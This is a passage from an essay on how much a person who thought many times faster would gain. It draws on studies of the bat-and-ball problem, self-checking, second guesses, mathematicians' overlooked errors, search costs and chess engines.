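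Andrew Meyer, who has studied the problem extensively with Frederick, also doubts that many people solve it by intuition. In CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, he objects that many of the apparently intuitive solutions came from people who had already seen several versions of it. They may have been quickly applying a method they had worked out earlier. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd, in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, considers the dispute unresolved. When people in his own research reasoned aloud as they answered, the rate of correct answers without reflection ranged from about 20% to 80%, with the higher rates on the bat-and-ball problem.

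### Hints, warnings and explanations

Meyer and Frederick published the largest investigation of the problem in 2023. They wanted to know where the wrong answer comes from and what would make people reconsider it. The paper's abstract, quoted in *Now here's a tour de force for ya* (2024), reports 59 studies with 72,310 participants.

One of their methods was simply to tell people that the tempting answer was wrong. *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn't Easy To Overcome* describes the four groups into which they sorted people:

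- Reflective people get the answer right to begin with.
- Careless people give the tempting answer, but solve the problem once they learn that it is wrong.
- Hopeless people can't or won't solve the problem even then.
- Stubborn people repeat the tempting answer after hearing that it is wrong.

When people could change their answer after this hint, the proportion who were right rose by 16 to 22 percentage points. The people who corrected themselves could already solve the problem and needed only a reason to doubt their first answer. Byrd reports that nearly half of the online participants stuck with 10 cents despite the hint. Some people kept their first answer even when the researchers gave them the correct one.

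Encouraging people to take extra time had little effect, which Meyer calls "somewhat disappointing". This may be partly because most people who gave the tempting answer were completely sure of it. They were also bad at noticing evidence against it. In one experiment, Meyer and Frederick used a version in which the bat and ball cost $110 together and the bat cost $100 more than the ball. They told one group that the bat cost $100 and the ball $10, and asked whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone said yes. Another group worked out the prices for themselves, and most arrived at the same $100 and $10. When asked the same question, three-quarters tried to argue that these prices did differ by $100.

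People who could do the subtraction for someone else's prices got it wrong for their own. Having more time to check an answer doesn't help much if people adjust the check to fit the answer.

Meyer expects people to make the same kind of mistake with loans. Someone who borrows $100 and repays $10 a month for a year pays back $120, which looks like 20% interest. But because the borrower returns most of the money well before the year ends, the effective annual rate is 41.3%. He predicts that people will still answer 20% after someone points out the early repayments.

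*You're wrong!* (Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys, 2020) found in two studies that telling people whether their answers were right had no significant effect on average beyond that of repetition. Participants solved 15 versions of the bat-and-ball problem and 15 control problems in three blocks, and half of them got this feedback during the middle block. The few who did improve had hesitated more over the tricky versions beforehand, and they took longer to think after they learned that they were wrong.

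These studies were much smaller than Meyer and Frederick's. A poster by Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys (2019), *Repeated practice and feedback have minimal impact on the bat-and-ball problem*, reports 50 participants for one and 80 for the other, so the studies could have missed a modest benefit. The tasks also differed. Meyer and Frederick ruled out a particular answer and let people try the same question again, which is easier than using a series of wrong answers to work out what all the versions have in common.

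A short explanation worked far better. Boissin and colleagues gave 104 people the original problem, and 21% got it right. The researchers then told everyone that the answer was 5 cents, that many people say 10, and that a 10-cent ball would bring the total to $1.20. On the next version, about a banana and an apple, 68% were right. After another explanation, people had only 6.5 seconds to read and answer a third version. Of the 89 who answered in time, 54% were right, compared with 25% of the same people on the original problem.

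This preliminary test had no untrained group for comparison, and the third version offered a choice of four answers, which made guessing easier. The two main studies, with 99 people each, compared trained with untrained participants. After training, most people gave the right answer as their first response, and a follow-up found that the effect lasted at least two months.

A few sentences of explanation from someone else therefore helped more than fifty unaided attempts. An accelerated thinker can make many more attempts, but thinking faster doesn't give her that explanation.

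### Time pressure and knowing the right rule

Other experiments show clear benefits from having enough time. In *Does the Cognitive Reflection Test Work with Chinese College Students?*, students did significantly worse on problems of the bat-and-ball type with a time limit than without one. These students were better at the problem than most groups, averaging 87% in a separate pen-and-paper experiment. Many of them presumably knew how to solve it, and the tight deadline interfered.

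A time limit can lower accuracy even when people have time to spare. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* reports an experiment with Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern. A 20-minute limit gave almost everyone enough time to finish without hurrying, and the average participant had half the time left at the end. But people still rushed, and their accuracy fell. They also made less use of constructive matching, which means working out what the missing piece should look like before looking for it among the options.

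An accelerated person might benefit here without using most of her extra time. If she knew that a 20-minute test would feel like two weeks, she would have no reason to rush and might choose the slower, better method. That would improve her performance, but only to the level she could already reach at normal speed without a deadline.

In one experiment, Lawson and colleagues measured how much hurrying worsens people's answers and how much slowing down improves them. They gave 1,706 people twelve statistical questions online, all of a kind that tends to produce familiar mistakes. They asked one group to give its first answer as fast as possible and another to reflect deeply, while a control group worked at its own pace.

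| Instruction | Typical time per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as fast as possible | 25 seconds | 52.2% |
| Work at your own pace | 33 seconds | 58.9% |
| Reflect before answering | 41 seconds | 61.6% |

People did 6.7 percentage points worse with eight seconds less to think, but only 2.7 points better with eight seconds more. The harm from hurrying was clear in every analysis, while the benefit of slowing down was statistically significant in only some. Earlier researchers often compared fast thinkers with slow ones without a control group. Here, the difference in that comparison is 9.4 points, most of which comes from the harm of being rushed.

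Lawson and colleagues also tested whether people knew the statistical rule behind each question. One question describes Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many people judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. At least a day before the Linda question, participants had answered an easier one, ranking how likely Sally's car was to have Bluetooth speakers, to be green, or to be both. Nothing about Sally makes the combination tempting, so a right answer suggests some grasp of the rule.

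There were two such easy questions for each rule, and people who got them right did much better on the matching hard questions. For someone with a 59% chance of answering a hard question correctly, the researchers estimate that one more correct answer to the easy questions about the relevant rule goes with a rise to about 72%. The instruction to reflect goes with a rise to only about 61%, which could be due to chance. These estimates adjust for education, numeracy, scores on reflection tests and knowledge of the other rules. The researchers didn't assign knowledge at random, so some of the advantage may still come from other differences between people, but Boissin and colleagues' training experiments make it more plausible that knowledge itself helps.

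Lawson and colleagues distinguish three groups: experts, who can give a good answer immediately; people who know the relevant rule but need time to recall and apply it; and people who don't know the rule. Only the second group should benefit from more time. People who don't know the rule may just apply a faulty method more carefully.

Their own data support this only in part. The instruction to reflect didn't help people who knew the rule more than it helped others, and the evidence that hurrying hurt them more was weak. Knowing the rule helped people more if they also scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Reflective people may use the rules they know in a way that an instruction to slow down can't reproduce.

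### From minutes to years

In all of these experiments, people spent only minutes on each problem. The large bonus in Nairobi made students think roughly 1.4 times as long. At k = 1,000, a person who now spends three minutes on a question could spend 50 hours on it in the same clock time. Among the Nairobi students, each additional minute was associated with a gain of one percentage point, but that correlation is far too weak to extrapolate to 50 hours, and the fifty-version experiment suggests that progress can stop early. But nobody in that experiment spent a whole day on a single version, so it can't rule out slow progress by people who do.

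Bonuses are also an imperfect substitute for speed, because they change effort as well as time. A bonus worth a month's income may make someone concentrate harder, or it may make her nervous. Enke and colleagues mention earlier research in which people performed worse under pressure in tests of memory, creativity and motor skill. A speedup gives someone more time but no extra reward, so she might use a smaller share of her time than the Nairobi students used of theirs.

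Researchers study these questions because they mislead people, and Lawson and colleagues caution that the questions are unlike many real situations. Raoelison and De Neys's 61% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of someone's everyday mistakes that would remain after more thought. Many of those mistakes are slips or unfinished calculations that more time could fix.

With years to think, a person could also study probability theory, learn why base rates matter, and recheck her old answers, which she couldn't do in an hour in a laboratory. Boissin and colleagues' results suggest that the lesson that corrects her error might take only a minute to read. But she would have to suspect that she needed it, and most of the people who said 10 cents were certain they were right.

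## How well can people find mistakes in their own reasoning?

With years of subjective time, a person could recheck every argument she has ever made, but she would correct only the mistakes she can recognise. Suppose she has written a long report with 100 errors. Twenty look right to her, and she would miss them however many times she reread the report. She can recognise the other 80, but on each reading she overlooks half of those that remain.

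| Reading | Errors she finds (on average) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 20.1 |

In general, if a share s of errors is invisible to the checker, and each check misses a visible error with probability q, the share that survives n checks is

s + (1 − s)qⁿ

Here s = 0.2 and q = 0.5, so 60% of the errors remain after one check and 22.5% after five, and the share never falls below 20%. A speedup of k = 10 gives her nearly all the benefit of any larger speedup, as it did for the driver who averaged his estimates.

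A person who keeps rereading her own report finds fewer errors each time and eventually none. The same thing would happen if she had caught every error, so her results would mislead her about whether any remain. Suppose she checks 1,000 proofs many times, and half of them contain a single error. If she catches 400 of the 500 flawed proofs, she approves the other 100 along with the 500 sound ones. One in six of the proofs she approves is then wrong, and she can't lower that share by rereading them.

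A colleague whose blind spots were unrelated to hers would miss only a fifth of the 20 errors she leaves, or about 4, but one with the same training might miss nearly all of them.

The calculation favors her in one way, because it treats every reading as a fresh chance to notice each visible error. Someone who has missed an error five times may well miss it a sixth time.

### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

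People can sometimes see a flaw in an argument once they believe someone else wrote it. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) gave 237 people five short logic problems online. For each problem, participants chose one of five answers and wrote down their reasons. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and another participant's answer and argument, and could change their answer.

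For one of the problems, the researchers told each participant that she had given a different answer from her real one, and they presented her real answer and written argument as the other person's. The answer they credited to her was the right one if she had been wrong, and the most common wrong one if she had been right.

Trouche and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 174 people. The table covers only the participants who did not report noticing the swap.

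| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer was right | 41% | 43% |
| Had the right answer before the swap | 41% | 43% |
| Had the right answer after it | 62% | 64% |

More than half of these people rejected reasons they had found good enough to write down a few minutes earlier. They were also better than chance at telling good arguments from bad, since they rejected more of their arguments for wrong answers than for right ones.

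In the second experiment, participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer as they did so. They changed 17% of the wrong answers and 13% of the right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Justifying an answer therefore did little to help people notice that it was wrong.

About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the swap (53% in the first experiment and 46% in the second), and the researchers left them out of the results. The true share may be lower, because only about a third of those who claimed to have noticed could pick out the altered problem. People who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to notice, so the results may not apply to careful reasoners. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2015), in a post also titled *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, suggests that some of those who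 remained may not have been paying much attention to the problems or their own answers. But inattention doesn't easily explain why people rejected wrong arguments more often than right ones.

People probably rejected some of their own arguments out of loyalty to an answer rather than because they spotted flaws. They tend to stick with an answer they believe is theirs, and the swap made them believe a different answer was theirs. That would help explain why they rejected about four in ten of their correct arguments.

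The swap also showed participants who had been wrong the right answer, presented as their own, so they only had to keep it. A lone thinker who rejects her old argument still has four other answers to choose from. Even with the help of the swap, a strong reasoner who starts out right 80% of the time would end up right about 60% of the time at the rates in the first experiment, because she would discard so many correct answers.

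### Tests that can only succeed

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason published an experiment now known as the 2-4-6 task. Most people in it tested their beliefs by choosing cases that could not have shown them they were wrong.

Wason told each participant that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. She could propose other sets of three numbers, and he would tell her whether each one fitted. When she felt sure of the rule, she announced it. A typical participant suspects that the numbers must go up in twos. She tries 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, then 101, 103, 105, and learns that each set fits. She announces her rule, but it is wrong, because Wason's rule is any three numbers in increasing order. Only 6 of his 29 participants announced the correct rule without announcing a wrong one first.

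The participant needed to try a set that she expected to fail, such as 1, 2, 3. Wason would have said that it fitted, and she would have known that her rule, that the numbers go up in twos, was too narrow. Infinitely many sets follow that rule, so a faster thinker could propose a million of them, hear "yes" each time, and grow more confident in the wrong rule.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha replied in 1987 that trying cases one expects to succeed, which they called a positive test strategy, is often sensible. The strategy fails in Wason's task because his rule is much broader than the usual guess, so everything that fits the guess also fits the rule. When a guess is too broad, positive tests are the ones that expose it. Someone might guess, for example, that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is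 41 × 41. A fast thinker who kept trying cases would find this exception sooner than a slow one.

Positive tests are also efficient when the thing to be explained is rare. Suppose 50 people in a town of 1,000 are ill, and a doctor suspects that everyone who drank from a certain well is ill and nobody else is. In fact, 60 people drank from it, and 40 of them are ill. If the doctor examines someone who drank from the well, she has a one in three chance of finding a healthy person, which would disprove her theory. If she examines someone who didn't, she has only about a 1% chance of finding one of the 10 other sick people, which would also disprove it. She should start with the people who drank from the well, even though she expects them to confirm her theory.

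Klayman and Ha's reply makes Wason's participants look less foolish, but a person in their position may still miss her mistake. Whether she can correct her guess by testing cases that should fit it depends on how the guess differs from the truth, and she doesn't yet know that. With plenty of subjective time, she can also test cases that shouldn't fit, if she thinks to try them.

### Reasoning as a tool for persuasion

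Hugo Mercier, who worked with Trouche on the swapped arguments, and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber think that people defend their own views and criticise other people's because reasoning evolved for debate. They call this the argumentative theory of reasoning in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They use "reasoning" to mean thinking in which a person is aware of both a conclusion and the reasons for it. They think most everyday inference, such as recognising a face or guessing what a speaker means, happens without awareness of the reasons.

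Mercier and Sperber's argument starts from communication. People gain a great deal from what others tell them, but speakers can lie or be mistaken. Listeners protect themselves by judging how far to trust the speaker and by checking whether the claim fits what they already believe. If listeners won't accept a claim on trust, the speaker can start from premises they do accept and show that the claim follows. Mercier and Sperber hold that the main function of reasoning is to produce such arguments and to judge those of other people.

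Someone trying to persuade needs arguments for her own side, and she can start with a weak one because the listener will object and she can then improve it. The listener has to be stricter, because accepting a bad argument could lead to a false belief. Trouche and colleagues found roughly this difference in strictness. They also cite studies in which people who had failed a reasoning problem were convinced by someone else's argument for the right answer.

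If the theory is right, reasoning is poorly suited to solitary thought. When someone thinks alone, nobody objects to her weak opening argument, so she never has to improve it. Over a subjective century, she might produce a great many arguments for whatever she believed in the first week.

The more common view among psychologists, as Mercier and Sperber acknowledge, is that the main function of reasoning is to improve an individual's own thinking. People plan journeys, solve puzzles and prove theorems alone, and some correct their first answer to the bat-and-ball problem without help. Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning sometimes corrects mistakes, but they doubt that this benefit is large enough to explain why people evolved the ability, given its drawbacks, including the new mistakes it can introduce.

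Another objection is that the experiments are only indirect evidence about evolution. A person who thinks her view is probably right may look for support first because that seems the quickest way to confirm it. Klayman and Ha's positive test strategy, which does not depend on an audience, would also make her favour her own hypothesis.

The theory also leaves open how well people could learn to reason alone. Mercier and Sperber compare reasoning to the human foot, which is better adapted to walking than to running but can do both. Someone with centuries to practise might become good at arguing with herself even if reasoning evolved for arguing with others.

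### Asking oneself for a second opinion

Psychologists have measured how much a person gains by answering the same question twice. They usually ask for a number so they can average the two answers and check whether the average is closer to the truth. The formula for repeated attempts implies that errors shared by both answers limit the gain, and a series of competitions in Dutch casinos shows that this limit can be severe.

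In each of three years, visitors guessed how many small objects were in a container shaped like a champagne glass, for a share of €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these guesses. About 60,000 people a year guessed more than once, and the average of their first two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. But the researchers estimate that averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be only about as accurate as averaging one guess each from two people.

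Some of the improvement came from learning between guesses. Without it, unlimited guesses from one person are worth about one and a half people. The reason is that each person tended to guess too high or too low every time, and these personal biases varied about twice as much as the random noise in anyone's guesses. Suppose the biases have a variance of 2 and the noise has a variance of 1, so a single guess has a variance of 3. One person's endless guesses remove the noise and leave 2. Averaging one guess from each of T people leaves 3/T, which is equal to 2 when T is 1.5. (Everyone may also share a bias, and neither kind of averaging removes that.)

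People's guesses became more independent when they waited longer between them. The correlation between someone's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they made both at once, and about 0.5 when several weeks passed. The gain from averaging the guesses rose from 16–18% to about 30%. However, participants chose when to guess and could talk to each other in between, so forgetting may not fully explain the difference.

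In a 2008 experiment, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess for each. Averaging the two guesses reduced squared error by about 8% compared with the first guess alone when people made the second guess immediately, and by about 18% when they made it three weeks later.

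*Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with 611 students. Averaging each person's two guesses again reduced the error, but by about 8% without a delay and only about 10% with one. The delay made a clear difference only when the researchers compared the average with the second guess instead of the first, and they call the evidence that waiting helps mixed.

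#### Arguing against the first guess

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to make a person's second guess more independent of the first without a delay between them. They asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half of the students then simply guessed again. The other half had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was more likely too high or too low, and guess again on that basis.

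In Herzog and Hertwig's study, averaging a student's two guesses reduced the error by 0.3% for students who just guessed again and by 4.1% for those who argued against their first guess. Averaging a student's first guess with another randomly chosen student's reduced the error by 7.1%. Herzog and Hertwig concluded that a person's opposing opinion is worth about half as much as someone else's opinion.

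White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* (2013), reanalysed Herzog and Hertwig's data and found that arguing against oneself had no advantage over simply guessing again. Herzog and Hertwig had measured the improvement on each question and taken each student's median. Students who simply guessed again repeated their first answer about 20% of the time, while those who argued against themselves almost never did. Each repeated answer counted as no improvement, which helped to push the median down to zero for 29 of the 51 students in the group that guessed again. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging the two answers, and found that it fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

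Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accepted that the advantage of dialectical bootstrapping depends on the measure. They replied that the technique is meant to get people to change their answers, so a measure may take into account whether they did.

Later experiments suggest that the benefit of a second guess depends on how hard the question is. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025), in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, asked some people to make their second guess as if they were a friend who often disagrees with them. In the first experiment, the correlation between their two guesses was 0.33, compared with 0.74 for people who guessed again as themselves. Taking the friend's view helped on hard questions but hurt on easy ones, where the first guess was already close and a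 very different second guess pulled the average away from the truth.

A person thinking alone would find that advice difficult to follow, because Van de Calseyde and Efendić called a question hard if people's first guesses were far from the right answer, and she doesn't know the right answer. Judging her first guess may also be a mistake. Chicago Booth's *The Hazards of Second-Guessing* describes research by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons in which the benefit of a second guess could disappear when people had to evaluate their first one explicitly, as Herzog and Hertwig's instructions require.

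Skilled people may have even less to gain from asking themselves again. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked how many there were. After 12 practice rounds that revealed the right answer, people were much more accurate, but each person's guesses now varied so little that averaging them didn't help. Averaging guesses from different people still helped.

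### Errors that mathematicians missed

A guess about asterisks takes seconds, but an accelerated thinker would be building arguments that take years. Mathematicians build such arguments at normal speed, and they can in principle check every step without an experiment. People remember the spectacular failures because errors that an author catches before publication usually leave no record, but many authors probably catch a great deal. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described a mathematician's work as 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations*.

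#### Kempe and the four colours

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister and mathematician, published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. He supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the one with the fewest countries, which must contain a country with at most five neighbours. Four colours would be enough for the rest of the map, so he only had to free one of them for that country.

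Kempe freed a colour for a country by swapping colours among the countries around it. Starting from one neighbour, say a red one, he followed the connected chain of red and green countries and exchanged the two colours all along it. If the chain didn't reach a green neighbour, red was now available. This works for a country with up to four neighbours. As *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* explains, Kempe went wrong with five neighbours, where he relied on two swaps at once. Each swap is safe alone, because a chain of countries in other colours stops it from spreading to the wrong neighbour. But the first swap can recolour part of the chain that was blocking the second.

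Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, exposed the error in 1890 with a map on which Kempe's method fails. Sipka notes in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* that the rest of the mathematical community had missed it. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, Kempe published two improved versions of his proof in the eleven years before Heawood's discovery. The second interested the Edinburgh physicist Peter Guthrie Tait, who wrote two papers on the problem that also contained basic errors.

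Kempe's proof was invalid, but Wolfgang Haken and Kenneth Appel built on his approach to prove the four color theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

#### Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles is probably the closest real example of a brilliant person thinking alone for a long time. He worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly in secret, and announced a proof in Cambridge in June 1993. Earlier that year, as a precaution, he had explained a crucial part of the argument to his Princeton colleague Nick Katz in a series of lectures, and Katz found nothing wrong.

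Katz then became one of the referees and went through the manuscript line by line, sending Wiles questions. Wiles answered most of them quickly, but in August he found one he couldn't answer, because a step that was supposed to put a limit on the size of an algebraic object didn't work as generally as he needed. He repaired the proof in September 1994, with help from his former student Richard Taylor, by returning to an approach he had abandoned years before.

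At k = 1,000, Wiles's seven years of working alone would have taken about two and a half days, and the year or so of repairs about nine hours. But he had no reason to start the repairs until someone asked the right question, and Katz himself had missed the problem when he heard the argument as a lecture.

#### Voevodsky and proofs that nobody checks

Voevodsky's *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014) describes a mistake in his own work that he didn't accept for years. Around 1990, he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about higher-dimensional categories. In 1998, Carlos Simpson produced a counterexample but couldn't say where their proof went wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov considered the counterexample and decided that they were right. Voevodsky believed this until 2013, because he judged the counterexample by his confidence in the proof it contradicted.

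Voevodsky's other error was in a paper from the early 1990s on which he built some of his best-known work. He found it himself in 1999–2000, while lecturing to an audience that included Pierre Deligne, who took notes and checked every step. A key lemma was false as stated, though a weaker version was enough for his purposes. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars since 1993, and none had noticed the error. Voevodsky concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

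In an article by Quanta Magazine (2015), Voevodsky warned that mathematics was becoming so large and complex that mistakes could accumulate, since a flaw in one proof affects every proof that relies on it. An accelerated thinker who relied only on her own results would face this problem quickly. If the proof of each lemma has a 1% chance of containing an error she can't see, and a theorem needs 100 lemmas, there is only a 37% chance that all 100 proofs are sound. Some of the lemmas with flawed proofs might still be true, or easy to replace with weaker ones, as Voevodsky's was.

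### Checks for someone who thinks alone

An accelerated person could wait until she had forgotten her argument before checking it. If her memories fade at the same subjective rate as before, Vul and Pashler's three-week delay would take about half an hour of clock time at k = 1,000. She could also put her notes away for ten subjective years, or less than four days of clock time, and then read them almost as a stranger would. She might then be as critical as the people who didn't recognise their own arguments, without anyone having to deceive her. But she would still have the habits that produced the argument, so she might find the same faulty step convincing again.

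A fast thinker could also make a rule of arguing the opposing side. A mathematician might spend every second year trying to disprove what she had spent the previous year trying to prove. If Kempe had searched for maps that broke his colouring method, he might have found Heawood's counterexample, which would have been easier to recognise than to find. The studies of second guesses suggest caution about giving the opposing view equal weight on every question, because on easy questions it is often worse than the first view. When checking an argument, she can look for a specific flaw or counterexample and keep her original view if she doesn't find one.

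Voevodsky responded by writing proofs that a computer could check, so that the result wouldn't depend on how famous the author was or how familiar the argument looked. A formal version of Kempe's proof would have failed at the double swap. Quanta Magazine reported in 2015 that many mathematicians thought translating their work for a computer was too cumbersome to be worth the effort. The effort would matter much less to someone with a thousand times as much time to think, but she would mind waiting for the computer more, since it would run no faster than before.

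A proof checker can find errors a person can't see, but only in arguments she can write in its language. She also has to decide what the theorem should state. If she defines a term wrongly, the program may accept a valid proof of something she didn't mean, and she would have to notice the difference herself.

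## How much more of a search can a faster thinker complete?

Suppose a thinker judges every candidate correctly and never skips one, so only the deadline limits her search. Thinking faster will get her further through any search, but how much further depends on how fast the search grows.

If each step of a problem offers b choices, there are bᵈ lines to examine at a depth of d steps. With a speedup factor of k she can examine k times as many lines, which takes her x steps deeper, where bˣ = k. So the extra depth is

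x = ln k / ln b

For the thief with the bicycle lock, b is 10. If he has time to try all 10,000 settings of a four-dial lock, a million-fold speedup lets him open a ten-dial lock, provided his hands speed up as much as his thinking. A chess player has about 35 to 38 legal moves in an average position, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. At b = 35, a million-fold speedup adds only 3.9 plies (moves by one player) to the search depth.

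For other problems, the work grows much more slowly with size. A host who checks every pair of n guests for a quarrel has about n²/2 pairs to check, so thinking a million times faster lets her handle 1,000 times as many guests in the same time. If she checks every group of three, the work grows as n³, and the same speedup lets her handle 100 times as many.

| Speedup factor (k) | Extra steps, b = 2 | Extra steps, b = 10 | Extra steps, b = 35 | Size of problem, n² | Size of problem, n³ |
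|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 1.3 | 10 times | 4.6 times |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 1.9 | 32 times | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 6 | 3.9 | 1,000 times | 100 times |

Speed changes the outcome only for problems just beyond the thinker's normal reach. Suppose b is 10 and she can normally search 5 steps deep before the deadline. At k = 1,000,000, she can search 11 steps deep, so the extra speed helps only if the solution is 6 to 11 steps deep.

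### The shortest route

A salesman wants the shortest route that visits 12 cities once each, starting and ending wherever he likes. The obvious method is to try every ordering. He has 12 choices for the first city, 11 for the second and so on, which makes 12 × 11 × … × 1 = 479,001,600 orderings, counting each route in both directions. Checking one ordering per second would be fast, since each requires adding up 11 distances, but he would still need about 15 years of nonstop work.

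A thirteenth city would multiply the work by 13, and a fourteenth would multiply that by 14. In fifteen years at a million times his old speed, he can try every ordering of 17 cities, which takes 356 trillion steps, but not of 18. That is five more cities than he could search in the same time at his old speed.

Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much better method in 1962. It relies on the fact that the best way to finish a route depends only on which cities the salesman has visited and where he is now. Suppose he has visited ten particular cities, ending in Turin. He could have visited the other nine in 362,880 different orders, but the method keeps only the shortest, because the best way to continue from Turin is the same for all of them.

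The method builds a table on this principle:

1. For every pair of cities, record the distance between them as the shortest route that visits both and ends in the second.
2. For every set of three cities and each possible last city, take the two routes through the other two cities that the table already holds, add the final leg to each, and record the shorter total.
3. Do the same for sets of four, five and so on, each time using the results for sets one city smaller.
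4. When the set includes every city, choose the shortest of the recorded routes.

The number of steps is about n²2ⁿ, so another city roughly doubles the work instead of multiplying it by n.

| | Original budget (479 million steps) | With k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Try every ordering | 12 cities | 17 cities |
| Held and Karp's method | 20 cities | 38 cities |

The better method takes the salesman from 12 cities to 20, while the speedup takes him only to 17. For any problem with at least 16 cities, the method cuts the number of steps by more than a factor of a million. The savings multiply when he has both, because the method reduces the number of steps and the speedup reduces the time each step takes. The speedup adds 18 cities if he uses the table but only five if he tries every ordering.

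The better method needs a lot more memory. Someone who tries every ordering has to remember only the best route so far, whereas the full table has n2ⁿ⁻¹ entries, or about 10 million for 20 cities and 5.2 trillion for 38. At 500 entries to a page, the salesman would fill 21,000 pages for 20 cities and 10 billion for 38. Thinking faster doesn't give him a larger memory or more paper, so he might run out of space long before he ran out of time. He could save space by recalculating some entries when he needs them, but that would use up part of his speedup.

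### Searches that begin badly

Trying every ordering of 12 cities always takes the same number of steps, but the length of many other searches depends on luck. Someone who solves a sudoku by guessing a digit and following its consequences might finish in ten minutes, or she could make an unlucky early guess and spend the whole afternoon on possibilities that can't work.

In the late 1990s the computer scientists Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and colleagues studied this effect with a similar puzzle, a partly filled grid in which every symbol must appear exactly once in each row and column. They ran one program on the same grid many times, varying only how it chose between options that looked equally good. Many runs ended almost immediately, but a few took vastly longer. Such running times are called heavy-tailed, because very long runs are far more common than the typical run would suggest. A run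 is often long because the program made a wrong choice early and has to rule out an enormous number of possibilities before it goes back and changes that choice.

Suppose the chance that a search is still unfinished after t hours is 1/√t, for any t above 1. Half of all searches finish within four hours, but 10% last more than 100 hours and 1% last more than 10,000. The average search time is infinite. Someone who relies on speed alone must think 100 times as fast (k = 100) to reduce her chance of failure from 10% to 1%.

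If she gives up every four hours and starts again with fresh choices, each attempt has a 50% chance of success. Attempts last three hours on average, because some succeed early, and she needs an average of two attempts, so she can expect to finish in six hours. Her chance of failing 25 times in a row, over 100 hours, is about 3 in 100 million. In this case restarting helps her far more than a hundredfold speedup would.

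Someone who has put 100 hours into a search may be reluctant to abandon it. But if she continues, her chance of finishing in the next four hours is only about 2%, compared with 50% if she starts afresh. The mathematician who spent ten subjective years trying to prove a false conjecture was in a similar position.

Restarting helps only if bad luck caused the delay. If every path to the solution takes a year, someone who starts again every month will never reach it. She may not know which kind of problem she has, or how long to wait before restarting. In 1993 Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman found a schedule that works without this knowledge, with attempts lasting 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 units of time and so on. It includes occasional long attempts in case short ones can't succeed, and on average it never takes very much longer than the best schedule for the problem.

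A restart also has to differ from the previous attempt. A program can choose a new starting point at random, but a person with unchanged habits may make the same first guess again because other options may never come to mind.

### What chess programs gain from more time

Chess programs provide some of the best measurements of how much extra searching helps, because researchers can give the same program more time and change nothing else. They measure strength in Elo points. Two players with equal ratings can each expect to score 50%, counting a draw as half a win. A player rated 100 points higher than the opponent can expect 64%, and one rated 400 points higher can expect 91%.

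Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. The program can immediately play the move the network rates highest, or it can first search, following promising moves and the opponent's replies and using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. In Braun's example, a move that wins a pawn looks best until the search finds a dangerous reply. The search can correct this first impression because it examines new consequences, whereas repeating the initial judgment any number of times would leave it unchanged.

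| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

The last tenfold increase added 137 points, enough to score about 69% against the version with a tenth of the searches. Each rating has a margin of error of roughly 50 points, so the true gains in the last two rows could be equal. That margin is much too small to explain why the first tenfold increase added more points than the later ones.

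Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, shows the same pattern. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements by its developers, includes matches in which Stockfish 14 (2021) had up to eight times as long to think as Stockfish 17 (2024). The table gives the average number of points Stockfish 14 gained each time its thinking time doubled.

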